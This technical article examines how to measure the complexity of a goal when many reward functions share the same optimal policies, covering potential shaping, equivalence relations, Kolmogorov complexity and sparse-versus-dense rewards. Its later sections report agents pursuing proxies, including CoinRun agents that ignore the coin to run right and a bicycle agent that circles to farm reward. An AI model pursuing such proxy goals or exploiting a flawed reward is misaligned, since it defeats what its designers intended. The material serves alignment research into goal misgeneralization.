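# How to Measure the Complexity of a Goal When Many Reward Functions Express It: Shortest Member, Canonical Form or Count of Encodings

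## Equivalent rewards and the length of a goal description

Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies agents that learn from rewards. A goal is normally expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to every step an agent can take, and the agent's task is to make the total as large as possible. Researchers also work in reverse, watching a system act and asking which reward function its behaviour would maximise. A goal attribution is the claim that pursuing a given reward function explains a system's behaviour well.

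An attribution is worth more if the goal is simple, and a natural way to measure simplicity is to count the bits needed to write the goal down. But one behaviour is usually optimal for infinitely many reward functions, which can differ greatly in length. "The complexity of the goal" could therefore mean the length of the shortest reward function that expresses it, the length of one standard representative, or a total that shrinks as the number of ways to write the goal grows. These measures can rank the same two goals in opposite orders.

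### A small environment

An environment consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state s' after action a in state s), a start distribution and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. An environment together with a reward function R(s, a, s') is a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

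G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and J(π) is the return that policy π earns on average. An optimal policy takes only actions that are best in their state.

An agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The top-right cell is the goal cell. It is terminal, so an agent that enters it stays there and earns nothing more. γ is 0.9, and R gives 1 to any move that enters the goal cell and 0 to every other move. This reward is sparse because only two of the 32 possible moves outside the goal cell (four in each of eight cells) earn anything.

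The quickest route takes four moves, so the best possible return is 0.9³ = 0.729. Slower routes earn less, and an agent that never arrives earns 0. A policy is optimal exactly when every move brings the agent closer to the goal cell. Four of the cells offer two such moves and the other four offer one, so 16 of the 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies are optimal.

### Why length counts against a goal

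Pick any of those 65,536 policies, however aimless, and call it π. Now define a reward that is 0 whenever the agent does what π does and −1 whenever it does anything else. Policy π earns 0 under this reward, nothing can earn more, and any departure from π costs at least 1. So π is optimal, and every deterministic policy in the grid is the perfect pursuit of some goal. (Penalties work better here than bonuses. With a bonus of 1 for each matching move, the agent might do best by staying out of the goal cell, where the bonuses stop.)

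People debating what it takes for an AI system to have goals have long observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) rules out any measure of goal-directedness under which every policy trivially maximises an idiosyncratic utility function that overfits its behaviour.

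One solution is to penalise rewards that take longer to describe. The made-to-fit reward has to list what π does in each cell, at two bits per cell, which comes to 16 bits plus a fixed overhead. Writing down π itself takes just as many bits, so attributing this reward to it explains nothing. The gap between the made-to-fit reward and a simple one widens quickly as the grid grows. On a hundred-by-hundred grid the list takes 19,998 bits, while "1 for entering this cell" needs 14 bits to name the cell and a short rule that does not grow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* uses this idea to define a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling it as a maximiser. A twitching robot does not meet this definition, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it just as well as one that models the world and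 searches for the behaviour that maximises a utility function fitted to twitching, and is shorter.

Another remedy, used in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, is to let the utility function depend only on a chosen set of variables that leaves out the system's own actions, which rules out a reward like the one built from π. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures simplicity by sparsity, to keep "convoluted, degenerate reward functions" from explaining a policy. In the grid, sparsity separates the two cases well enough, since the made-to-fit reward is non-zero on 24 of the 32 moves and the goal-cell reward on two. But sparsity, like length, is a property of one reward function, and the goal-cell reward has equivalents that are non-zero everywhere.

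Whichever measure is used, penalising longer goal descriptions assumes that the observer knows how the system gets from its reward to its behaviour. If the observer must also infer this step, called the planner, then a planner p that maximises R produces the same behaviour as a planner −p that minimises −R. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that, under mild conditions on the language, the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) have comparable complexity, so the observer cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its negative. Fixing the planner, for example as optimal choice, removes this symmetry, and comparing reward lengths then makes sense.

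### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described the best-known way to change a reward function without changing the goal. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and set

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses when it moves back. The reason this is harmless is that almost all of the added terms cancel. Over the first T steps of a trajectory, the added amount is

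(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on down the line. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write what survives as

G' = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, the middle term goes to zero because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the agent's actions. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

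In the grid, let Φ(s) be minus the number of moves from s to the goal cell. A move that brings the agent closer from distance d now earns 0.9 + 0.1d, plus 1 if it enters the goal cell. A bump into the wall earns 0.1d, and a move away earns 0.1d − 0.9. All 32 moves have a non-zero reward, so the reward is dense. The quickest route earns 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 2.0 on its four moves, for a discounted total of 4.729. An agent that bumps into the wall at the start forever earns 0.4 a step, for a discounted total of 4. Under the sparse reward these two policies earned 0.729 and 0, so both totals have risen by exactly 4, which is −Φ at the start.

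If the potential Φ(s) is instead the best return obtainable from s, then the best return in the shaped problem is zero from every state, as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out. In the grid, the reward becomes 0 on each of the 12 moves that bring the agent closer to the goal, including any move into the goal cell, and negative on the other 20. The notes credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, well before researchers in reinforcement learning took it up.

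If an episode ends at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains after the cancellation, and it depends on the state where the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two terminal states from a state of potential 0. The first has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly picks the first for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential of terminal states to zero prevents this, and both potentials in the grid do so.

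Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the transition probabilities, any change to the reward other than shaping or positive scaling can make the optimal policy worse in some environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that shaping is still the only safe term to add when some transitions are known to be impossible, provided that the remaining transitions allow an environment in which the agent can control which of two next states it reaches.

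### When two rewards count as one goal

"The same goal" can mean several things, and each meaning sorts reward functions into equivalence classes of a different size. Under the strictest meaning, identity, every class has one member and the problem disappears. But doubling every number in R would then give a new goal, which few people would accept.

Under the next relation, two rewards express the same goal if they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. This puts the sparse grid reward and both of its shaped versions in one class.

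A coarser relation requires only that the two rewards put all policies in the same order in the given environment. Skalse and Abate proved that this holds exactly when the rewards differ by shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) had introduced S'-redistribution earlier, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It moves reward between the possible successor states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the grid is slippery, so that each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. From a cell next to the goal cell, the move toward the goal has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Now let the reward be 0 when that move succeeds and 4 when the agent slips. The expected reward is still 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and every policy has the same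 expected return as before. The new reward therefore expresses the same goal in this environment, although read literally it rewards slipping next to the goal cell.

On the original grid, where transitions are deterministic, S'-redistribution can only change the rewards for transitions that never happen. A full table of R(s, a, s') has 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 entries, of which only 36 describe possible transitions, so anyone who wants a short description can fill in the other 288 with whatever values make it shortest.

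The coarsest relation requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies in the given environment. Skalse and Abate characterise it as follows. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state s and action a,

expected value of R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ plays the part of the best obtainable return under R₂. One can choose it freely and then set the suboptimal actions as low as one likes. In the grid, take Ψ = 0 and let R₂ be −1 for every move that fails to bring the agent closer and 0 otherwise. The optimal policies are the same 16 as under the sparse reward, but the order of the rest has changed. An agent that bumps into the wall for ever and one that steps back and forth between the first two cells both earn 0 under the sparse reward.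 Under R₂ they earn −10 and about −4.74.

| Two rewards are one goal if they | Changes allowed | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| are identical | none | nothing |
| are equal up to shaping and positive scaling | adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s), multiplying by c > 0 | γ |
| order all policies in the same way | shaping, scaling, S'-redistribution | γ and the transition probabilities |
| have the same optimal policies | any change with a suitable Ψ | γ and the transition probabilities |

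Each relation contains the one before it, so the equivalence classes grow down the table. The table omits the start distribution because Skalse and Abate show that, if every state is reachable, two rewards that order the policies the same way for one start distribution do so for all of them.

If the floor were no longer slippery, the reward for slipping would have an expected value of zero for every action, and all policies would tie. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for any reward and any second environment with different transition probabilities, S'-redistribution in the first environment can give the reward any expected value in the second, for every state and action where the two environments differ. Under the two coarser relations, then, a class represents a goal only relative to a particular environment. Someone who wants the attributed goal to predict behaviour elsewhere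 has a reason to prefer the shaping relation, which depends only on γ. However, the shaping relation produces smaller classes and separates rewards that no behaviour in the original environment could distinguish.

### Codes, programs and K

To speak of the length of a reward function, one needs a language to write it in. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, treat a language as a decoding function D that turns binary strings, the code words, into objects. An object may have several code words. Its description length is the length of the shortest:

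L(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) over all code words p with D(p) = x,

where ℓ(p) is the number of bits in p.

A code is prefix-free if no code word is the beginning of another. For example, if the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 stand for the numbers 1 to 4, the string 0111100 can only be read as 1, 4, 2, 1, because a reader can always tell where a word ends. This property limits how many short code words a code can have. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all code words p of a prefix-free code is at most 1, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The four words above give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth word can be added.

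The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts on a fixed universal machine, which is one that can simulate every other. The programs form a prefix-free set, meaning that none is the beginning of another. For a function, such as a reward function, K is the length of the shortest program that computes it, to any requested precision if its values are real numbers. Multiplying a non-zero reward by positive constants gives uncountably many equivalent rewards, but there are only countably many programs. Nearly all rewards in such a reward's equivalence class therefore have no program that computes them, and the rest of this section considers only those that do.

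The choice of machine or programming language has a limited effect on K. Grünwald and Vitányi explain this with LISP and Java. A Java-to-LISP compiler can be written in LISP, and placing it in front of any Java program gives a LISP program with the same output that is longer by a fixed amount. So K measured in LISP exceeds K measured in Java by at most a constant that depends on the compiler and not on x, and a compiler in the other direction gives the reverse bound. The constant is negligible for large objects, but a compiler can easily run to thousands of bits, so a difference of four bits between two goals may well reverse in another language. Statements about a few bits are exact only relative to one fixed code. K is also uncomputable. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for x, but no general method can establish that the shortest has been found.

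K does make the complaint about made-to-fit rewards precise. At most a fraction 2^(m−n) of n-bit strings have a K of m or less. Hence at most one in 1,024 of the deterministic policies on the hundred-by-hundred grid has a description at least ten bits shorter than its 19,998-bit list of moves. A reward built to fit any of the other policies needs a description nearly as long as that list, up to a constant.

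### The three measures

Let C be an equivalence class of reward functions under one of the relations in the table, and fix a prefix-free code. The shortest-member length is

L_min(C) = the minimum of L(R) over all R in C.

For the canonical length, one first needs a canonicaliser, a rule c that sends every reward in a class to the same member of that class. Jenner and colleagues define one for shaping classes. Then

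L_can(C) = L(c(C)).

The summed length counts every code word of every reward in the class:

L_sum(C) = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all code words p with D(p) in C.

The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the decoder produces some reward in C when its input bits are fair coin tosses. By the Kraft inequality, the sum is at most 1, so L_sum is never negative.

Suppose a class has just four members that the code can express, each with a single code word, of 8, 9, 9 and 12 bits. Suppose also that the canonicaliser selects the 12-bit one. The shortest-member length is 8 and the canonical length is 12. For the summed length,

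2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁹ + 2⁻⁹ + 2⁻¹² = 33/4096,

and −log₂(33/4096) is about 6.96. The 12-bit reward contributes one part in 33 of this sum, and without it the summed length would be exactly 7. The same reward settles the canonical length alone.

The three numbers always come in this order:

L_sum(C) ≤ L_min(C) ≤ L_can(C).

The first inequality holds because the shortest code word of the shortest member contributes 2^(−L_min) to the sum, and the other terms can only add to that. The sum is therefore at least 2^(−L_min), so its negative logarithm is at most L_min, with equality only if the class has a single code word. The second inequality holds because the canonical reward is a member of C, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest member. It could fail for a rule that picked its representative from outside the class.

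The number of code words limits how far L_sum can fall below L_min, the length of the shortest member. If there are N code words, each contributes at most 2^(−L_min) to the sum, so L_sum is at least L_min − log₂N. With four code words the gap is at most two bits, and in the example it is 1.04. If the class has infinitely many code words, this formula gives no bound, and the coding theorem for K is needed to supply one. No similar bound limits how far the canonical length can exceed L_min, because the definition of a canonicaliser allows it to select an extremely long member.

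The measures also respond differently to the choice of equivalence relation. A coarser relation merges classes, which cannot raise the minimum or lower the sum, so L_min and L_sum either fall or stay the same. L_can may rise or fall, because the rule may select a different representative from the larger class.

An observer who weighs goals by 2^(−length), as Grünwald and Vitányi do with K in what they call a rigorous form of Occam's razor, would give the example class 33 times as much weight by the sum as by the canonical form. That difference can change which of two goals counts as simpler. If a rival goal's class has only one code word, of 7 bits, its length is 7 by all three measures. The rival is then simpler than the example class by shortest member (7 against 8) and by canonical form (7 against 12), but more complex by the sum (7 against 6.96). If the rival's only code word has 10 bits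 instead, the example class is simpler by shortest member and by the sum, and the rival is simpler only by canonical form.

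## Cases where the dense reward is shorter than the intended sparse one

The code lengths in the last example were made up. In real environments, the length of a reward depends on what its description must specify. Designers tend to think of a goal as a place to reach or an object to get, and the natural way to write this down is a sparse reward for reaching or getting it, which has to identify the place or object. A dense reward with the same optimal policies can sometimes leave out that identification, which makes it shorter.

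The bit counts below assume a simple language with arithmetic, comparisons, whole-number constants and the agent's coordinates before and after each move. Identifying one of n cells takes log₂n bits. The rest of a rule such as "1 if the agent enters cell k, otherwise 0" takes a few more bits, but so does the rest of any other short rule, so the counts include only the bits that identify a target.

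### A fixed cost per step

An agent moves around a grid of 1,024 cells, and the episode ends when it enters the goal cell. The designer's reward is 1 for that last move and 0 for every other, so its description includes the goal cell's number, which takes 10 bits. A dense alternative gives the agent the same negative reward for every step until the episode ends, and its description contains no cell number.

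Potential shaping turns one into the other. Let Φ be 1/γ in every state before the end of the episode and 0 after it. (The potential after the end has to be 0 for the reason Grześ gave.) A move that does not end the episode earns 0 under the goal reward, and shaping changes this to

0 + γ · (1/γ) − 1/γ = −(1 − γ)/γ.

The move into the goal cell earns 1, and shaping changes it to

1 + γ · 0 − 1/γ = −(1 − γ)/γ.

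So every step now costs the same, including the last.

With γ = 0.9, the cost is 1/9, or about 0.111, per step. A three-step episode returns 0.9² = 0.81 under the goal reward and −0.111 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −0.301 under the step cost, a difference of 1.111, or 1/γ. An agent that arrives after N steps gets γ^(N−1) under the goal reward and γ^(N−1) − 1/γ under the step cost. An agent that never arrives gets 0 under the goal reward and −1/γ under the step cost. The step cost therefore lowers every policy's expected return by 1/γ, so the order of policies stays the same. Multiplying the cost by γ/(1 − γ), here 9, gives the familiar reward of −1 per step.

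Researchers have compared these two rewards since the 1990s, mostly because agents learn from them at very different speeds. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must find a goal state in a deterministic environment they initially know nothing about. Earlier work had concluded that this often takes exponential time, but they showed that a simple change in how the task is represented makes it tractable. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, explain the result for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the best return available from each action in each state. If all estimates start at zero and all rewards before the goal are zero, the agent has no guidance and wanders at random until it reaches the goal, which can take time exponential in the number of states. With a penalty for each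 step, the agent avoids actions it has already tried and reaches the goal within a number of steps proportional to |A||S|², where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states.

Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the initial estimates also works. The reason follows from a proof by Wiewiora, cited by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, that shaping with Φ has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ to the initial estimates. An agent that learns from the step cost with estimates of zero therefore behaves like one that learns from the goal reward with estimates of 1/γ. Because 1/γ is more than any action can return, every untried action looks attractive.

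The equivalence depends on the episode ending at the goal. If the agent could keep walking after visiting the goal cell, every move would cost the same for ever, every policy would have the same return, and the reward would express no goal. Müller and Kudenko note that, in general, adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), except at terminal states, where the potential has to be zero. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the goal reward is increased by 0.2 at every step, entering the goal cell at once returns 1.2 but wandering for ever returns 2, so the agent stays away from the goal.

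The equivalence also fails if the episode can end in a second way. Suppose the grid has a lava cell that kills the agent, and the goal reward gives 0 for entering it. An agent three steps from the goal and one step from the lava gets 0.81 for walking to the goal and 0 for walking into the lava. Under the step cost, it gets −0.301 for the goal and −0.111 for the lava, so it walks into the lava.

The derivation fails at the move into the lava, which earns 0 before shaping instead of 1. Shaping changes this to −1/γ, or −1.111, whereas the uniform penalty would be −0.111. An equivalent dense reward has to give the larger penalty for the lava, so its description must single out the lava cell, which takes 10 bits and cancels the saving. Leaving the potential at 1/γ after death would make the penalty uniform, but shaping would then leave a boundary term of γ^N · (1/γ) = γ^(N−1). This equals the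 return for reaching the goal in N steps, so dying would be rewarded as if the agent had reached the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the boundary term must not depend on the agent's actions, a condition this violates.

A pit that holds the agent for ever without ending the episode does no such damage. The agent keeps receiving −1/9 per step, for a discounted total of −1/γ from the start of the episode, like any other agent that never reaches the goal. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied traps of this kind, such as staircases for indoor robots. They found that a step cost without discounting guarantees a plan that is certain to reach the goal, if there is one, but that with discounting neither the step cost nor the goal reward guarantees this. The equivalence explains why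 the two discounted rewards fail together. Suppose that a one-step route has a 10% chance of dropping the agent into a pit and that a safe route takes three steps. With γ = 0.9, the goal reward gives 0.9 for the risky route and 0.81 for the safe one, and the step cost gives −0.211 and −0.301, so the risky route scores higher under both. Without discounting, the step cost gives the risky route an expected total of minus infinity, so the safe route scores higher.

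Step costs are attractive because they are easy to write. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) recommend a reward of −1 per step for robots that have to reach a target. In their simulated robot arm, the episode ends when the fingertip touches the target at near-zero velocity. The target's position and the speed limit are therefore in the termination rule rather than the reward.

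Some writers call a reward of −1 per step an extreme form of *sparse* reward, because it never changes and so gives the agent no information at any single step. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define the density of a reward as the share of transitions that earn more than a base amount. If the base amount is −1, the step cost has a density of zero. If density is instead the share of transitions with a non-zero reward, the step cost is fully dense. The comparison of lengths is the same whether the step cost is called sparse or dense.

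### Distance gained in a corridor

The step cost and the goal reward rank all policies the same way. A dense reward can also have the same optimal policies as a sparse one but rank the rest differently.

An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of 1,024 cells, numbered 0 to 1,023. It moves left or right, a move into an end wall leaves it where it is, and the episode never ends. The designer's reward is 1 for every step that finishes in the last cell, and specifying that cell takes 10 bits. The dense alternative is the distance gained, x' − x, which contains no constant, since x and x' are the numbers of the agent's cell before and after the move.

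Distance gained is a shaped form of a simpler reward. Start with (1 − γ)x', which pays the agent in proportion to how far right it is, and shape it with the potential Φ(x) = x:

(1 − γ)x' + γx' − x = x' − x.

The goal that x' − x expresses is therefore to be as far right as possible at every moment, with later moments counting for less. This reward differs from the shaping term, γx' − x, which on its own gives every policy the same return. Müller and Kudenko show that when the potential is positive and large enough, a small gain in potential earns a negative shaping reward. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, this happens from cell 10 onwards. For example, the step from cell 10 to cell 11 earns 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1.

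Always moving right is the only optimal policy under distance gained. After t steps the agent can be no farther than cell t or the last cell, whichever comes first. An agent that always moves right is at this limit after every step, and any move left puts it behind. The same argument holds from any other starting cell. Always moving right is also the only optimal policy under the designer's reward, because it gets the agent to the last cell as early as possible and keeps it there, pushing against the wall.

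The two rewards rank the other policies differently. Suppose policy P moves right to cell 1,022, one short of the last, then steps back and forth between cells 1,021 and 1,022 forever, while policy Q tosses a fair coin at every step. The designer's reward gives P nothing and Q a tiny positive return, because Q sometimes reaches the last cell. With γ = 0.9, the reward for distance gained gives P a return of almost exactly 10 and Q at most 5, because a coin-tossing agent gains on average half a cell per step against the left wall and nothing in the middle of the corridor. Since the two rewards rank P and Q in opposite orders, they express the same goal if that only means having the same optimal policies, but different goals under either of the finer relations.

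A reward for distance gained must also subtract distance lost. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto quote a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In the corridor, the same mistake gives the reward max(x' − x, 0), which is longer than the correct one. Under this faulty reward, an agent can earn 1 on every second step forever by going back and forth between two cells, while an agent that stays in the last cell earns nothing.

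### Height gained on a hill

In two dimensions the saving doubles. Suppose one cell of a 1,024-by-1,024 grid is the peak of a hill, and the height h falls by one with every step away from it. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. The sparse reward, "1 for every step at the peak", needs 10 bits to specify the peak's column and 10 for its row. The dense reward, "height gained", or h(s') − h(s), needs neither of these, provided that the language has a symbol for the height at the agent's position.

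The argument from the corridor also applies here. The height-gained reward is the reward (1 − γ)h(s') shaped with the potential h. The agent can gain at most one unit of height per step and cannot go higher than the peak, so a policy is optimal exactly when it climbs with every move and then stays at the top. These policies take the shortest routes to the peak, and they are also the optimal policies under the sparse reward. As in the corridor, the other policies rank differently under the two rewards. For example, an agent that stops halfway up earns some reward for height gained but none under the sparse reward.

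Without the altimeter, the result reverses and the dense reward is longer than the sparse one. In a language that has only coordinates, the height is a constant minus |x − p| − |y − q|, where (p, q) is the peak. This formula needs the 20 bits that specify the peak, as well as some arithmetic that "1 at the peak" does not need.

The equivalence also holds only if the hill is this regular. Suppose the agent stands on a lower summit of height 10, and to reach the true peak, of height 12, it must go down five steps and then up seven. With γ = 0.9, the descent loses 4.10 in discounted reward and the later climb gains only 3.08, so an agent rewarded for height gained stays on the lower summit. An agent rewarded for being at the peak crosses the valley, because it gets no reward for staying.

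### Go right or get the coin

In the fourth case, agents trained on a sparse reward learned behaviour that fits a different goal. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The reward was 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, and touching the coin ended the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

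"Go right" is not the only goal that would explain this. The agent might have been heading for the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. (The network has a second part, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So the two halves of one network fit two different proxies, and neither fits the coin.)

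In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and wrote both goals down as rewards. One is 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and the other is 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. On the training levels these are the same function, so they count as one reward there even under identity, the strictest relation. With the coin in random places, their agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A policy that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes look accidental. Their own algorithm then explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and produced two candidate rewards, corresponding to the coin and the right-hand end. One bit of human feedback was enough to choose between them. An agent trained on the chosen reward got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

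The reward for reaching the right-hand end is still sparse. The dense version of "go right" is the distance gained, and in CoinRun it is only roughly equivalent to the coin reward, even on the training levels, because the agent can die. Suppose the agent is 50 cells from the end. A fast route takes 50 steps, with a 10% risk of death on the last one, while a safe route takes 100 steps and gains one cell on every second step. With γ = 0.999, the value Langosco and colleagues used, the coin reward is higher for the safe route (9.06) than for the fast one (8.57). Distance gained is higher for the fast route (48.7) than for the safe one (47.6), because an agent that dies on the last step has already collected nearly all of its reward. So the optimal policies agree on levels where the quickest route is also safe and runs steadily to the right, but can differ elsewhere.

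How many bits shorter "go right" is than the coin reward depends on how the state of the game is described. If the description lists every object with one of eight types, singling out the coin takes 3 bits. If it consists of raw pixels, the coin reward needs a procedure for recognising coins, which is far longer than 3 bits, and distance gained needs a procedure for measuring movement. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are denser than the intended goal or use simpler features. But they are concerned with how easily a network can learn a proxy, which need not match the proxy's length in bits in any particular language.

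The rewards "go right" and "get the coin" have the same optimal policy in the corridor, but not once a level is added with the coin elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

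Under the definition in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a level fails to distinguish a proxy from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal. A stricter proxy, such as "go right without ever jumping higher than necessary", could meet this condition even if many policies that are optimal for reaching the coin were not optimal for the proxy. Sorting rewards into equivalence classes therefore requires the condition to hold in both directions.

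Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training only gets the agent to within ε of the best possible average return. If the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, is at most ε, some policy meets this standard and still pursues the proxy perfectly after training. With α at 2%, an agent could therefore ignore the coin and lose no more than 0.02 in average return. Langosco and colleagues' agents improved a lot at 2%, so they did better than this worst case. To address the problem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to keep choosing the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, which will be distinguishing levels for as long as the agent ignores the true goal.

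### Where the target went

In each case, something other than the reward settles where the agent ends up.

| Environment | Sparse reward | Dense reward | They are equivalent in that they | Bits to identify the sparse target | What identifies it instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with one terminal cell | 1 for reaching the goal cell | −1 per step | differ by shaping and scaling until the episode ends | 10 | the termination rule |
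| Corridor | 1 per step in the last cell | x' − x | have the same optimal policy | 10 | the end wall |
| Hill | 1 per step at the peak | h(s') − h(s) | have the same optimal policies | 20 | the height sensor |
| CoinRun | 10 for the coin | x' − x | have roughly the same optimal policies on the training levels | 3 with eight object types | where the coin was in training |

The dense and sparse rewards can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. If someone moves the terminal cell, an agent penalized for each step goes to the new one, while "1 for reaching cell 700" still refers to cell 700. If someone extends the corridor to 2,000 cells, the agent rewarded with x' − x walks to the new end. The agent with the sparse reward goes to cell 1,023 and, with no wall there to push against, keeps stepping off it and back on. Which agent does what the designer wanted depends on whether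 the designer meant cell 1,023 or the end of the corridor, wherever it might be. The short dense reward may well express the designer's intention better than the sparse one in the corridor, but it is clearly worse in CoinRun.

A full description of the environment still contains the 10 bits for the goal cell, because it has to include the termination rule, which specifies that cell. Someone who describes both the environment and the sparse reward therefore writes the cell number twice. A sparse reward could avoid this by referring to the environment. "1 when the episode ends" is sparse, contains no cell number and equals the goal reward if the goal is the only terminal cell. In the corridor, "1 when a move to the right leaves the agent where it was" identifies the last cell by its wall, again without a number, and the optimal policy is still to go right.

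So the savings in the table are for a language that can identify a place only by its coordinates. They shrink to a few bits if the language can look things up in the environment, as any universal language can when given the environment's description. But in practice, people who score goal attributions often use a small fixed language or a fixed list of features, and then the full saving remains.

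### Dense rewards that are longer

Most dense rewards are much longer than their equivalent sparse rewards. The simplest way to get a dense reward is to add a shaping term to the sparse one. The result expresses the same goal by construction, and its description contains the sparse reward's description plus a description of Φ, unless the sum simplifies, as it did for the step cost.

Φ can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose each of the 1,023 cells outside the goal in the 1,024-cell grid has a potential between 0 and 255, which takes 8 bits per cell, or 8,184 bits in total. Different potentials give different rewards, so this family contains 2^8184 rewards, all equivalent to "1 for reaching the goal cell". By the counting argument from the hundred-by-hundred grid, at most one in 1,024 of these potentials has a description ten or more bits shorter than the list of its values. Almost every reward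 in the family therefore takes more than 8,000 bits to describe, up to a constant, compared with 10 bits for the goal cell and none for the step cost.

Researchers have also built long dense rewards on purpose. Sowerby and colleagues looked for rewards that make a chosen target policy optimal and are easy to learn from. They used a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Its unknowns are the reward values, each between −1 and 1, and a margin δ. The constraints require the target policy's action to be better than any other action by at least δ in every state, both at the environment's discount factor and at a smaller one. The program maximises δ. They included the smaller discount factor because a reward that works with it requires less looking ahead.

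They tried this on a chain of 60 states, with the agent at one end and the goal at the other. When the program could choose only one value for the goal and one for all the other states, it chose 1 and −1. When it could choose a separate value for every state, it returned a jagged profile with 60 entries, negative everywhere before the goal. This reward still produced the target policy at a discount factor as low as 0.2128, while the two-value reward needed about 0.92. At 8 bits per entry, the profile takes 480 bits. Singling out the goal state takes 6. The extra bits buy a reward that works with less foresight, and the policy they describe is still "go right". (An optimiser could search the same set of rewards for one with as few non-zero entries as possible, and would then come back with something sparse.)

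Density alone did not help. The researchers picked another reward with a value for every state because it left almost no gap between the best action and the next best, and it did much worse than the jagged profile. They also generated about ten million rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, giving each state a random value. Of these, 5,000, or one in 2,000, made the target policy optimal. Those 5,000 belong to the class of rewards that express the goal, although nobody would write them down for that purpose.

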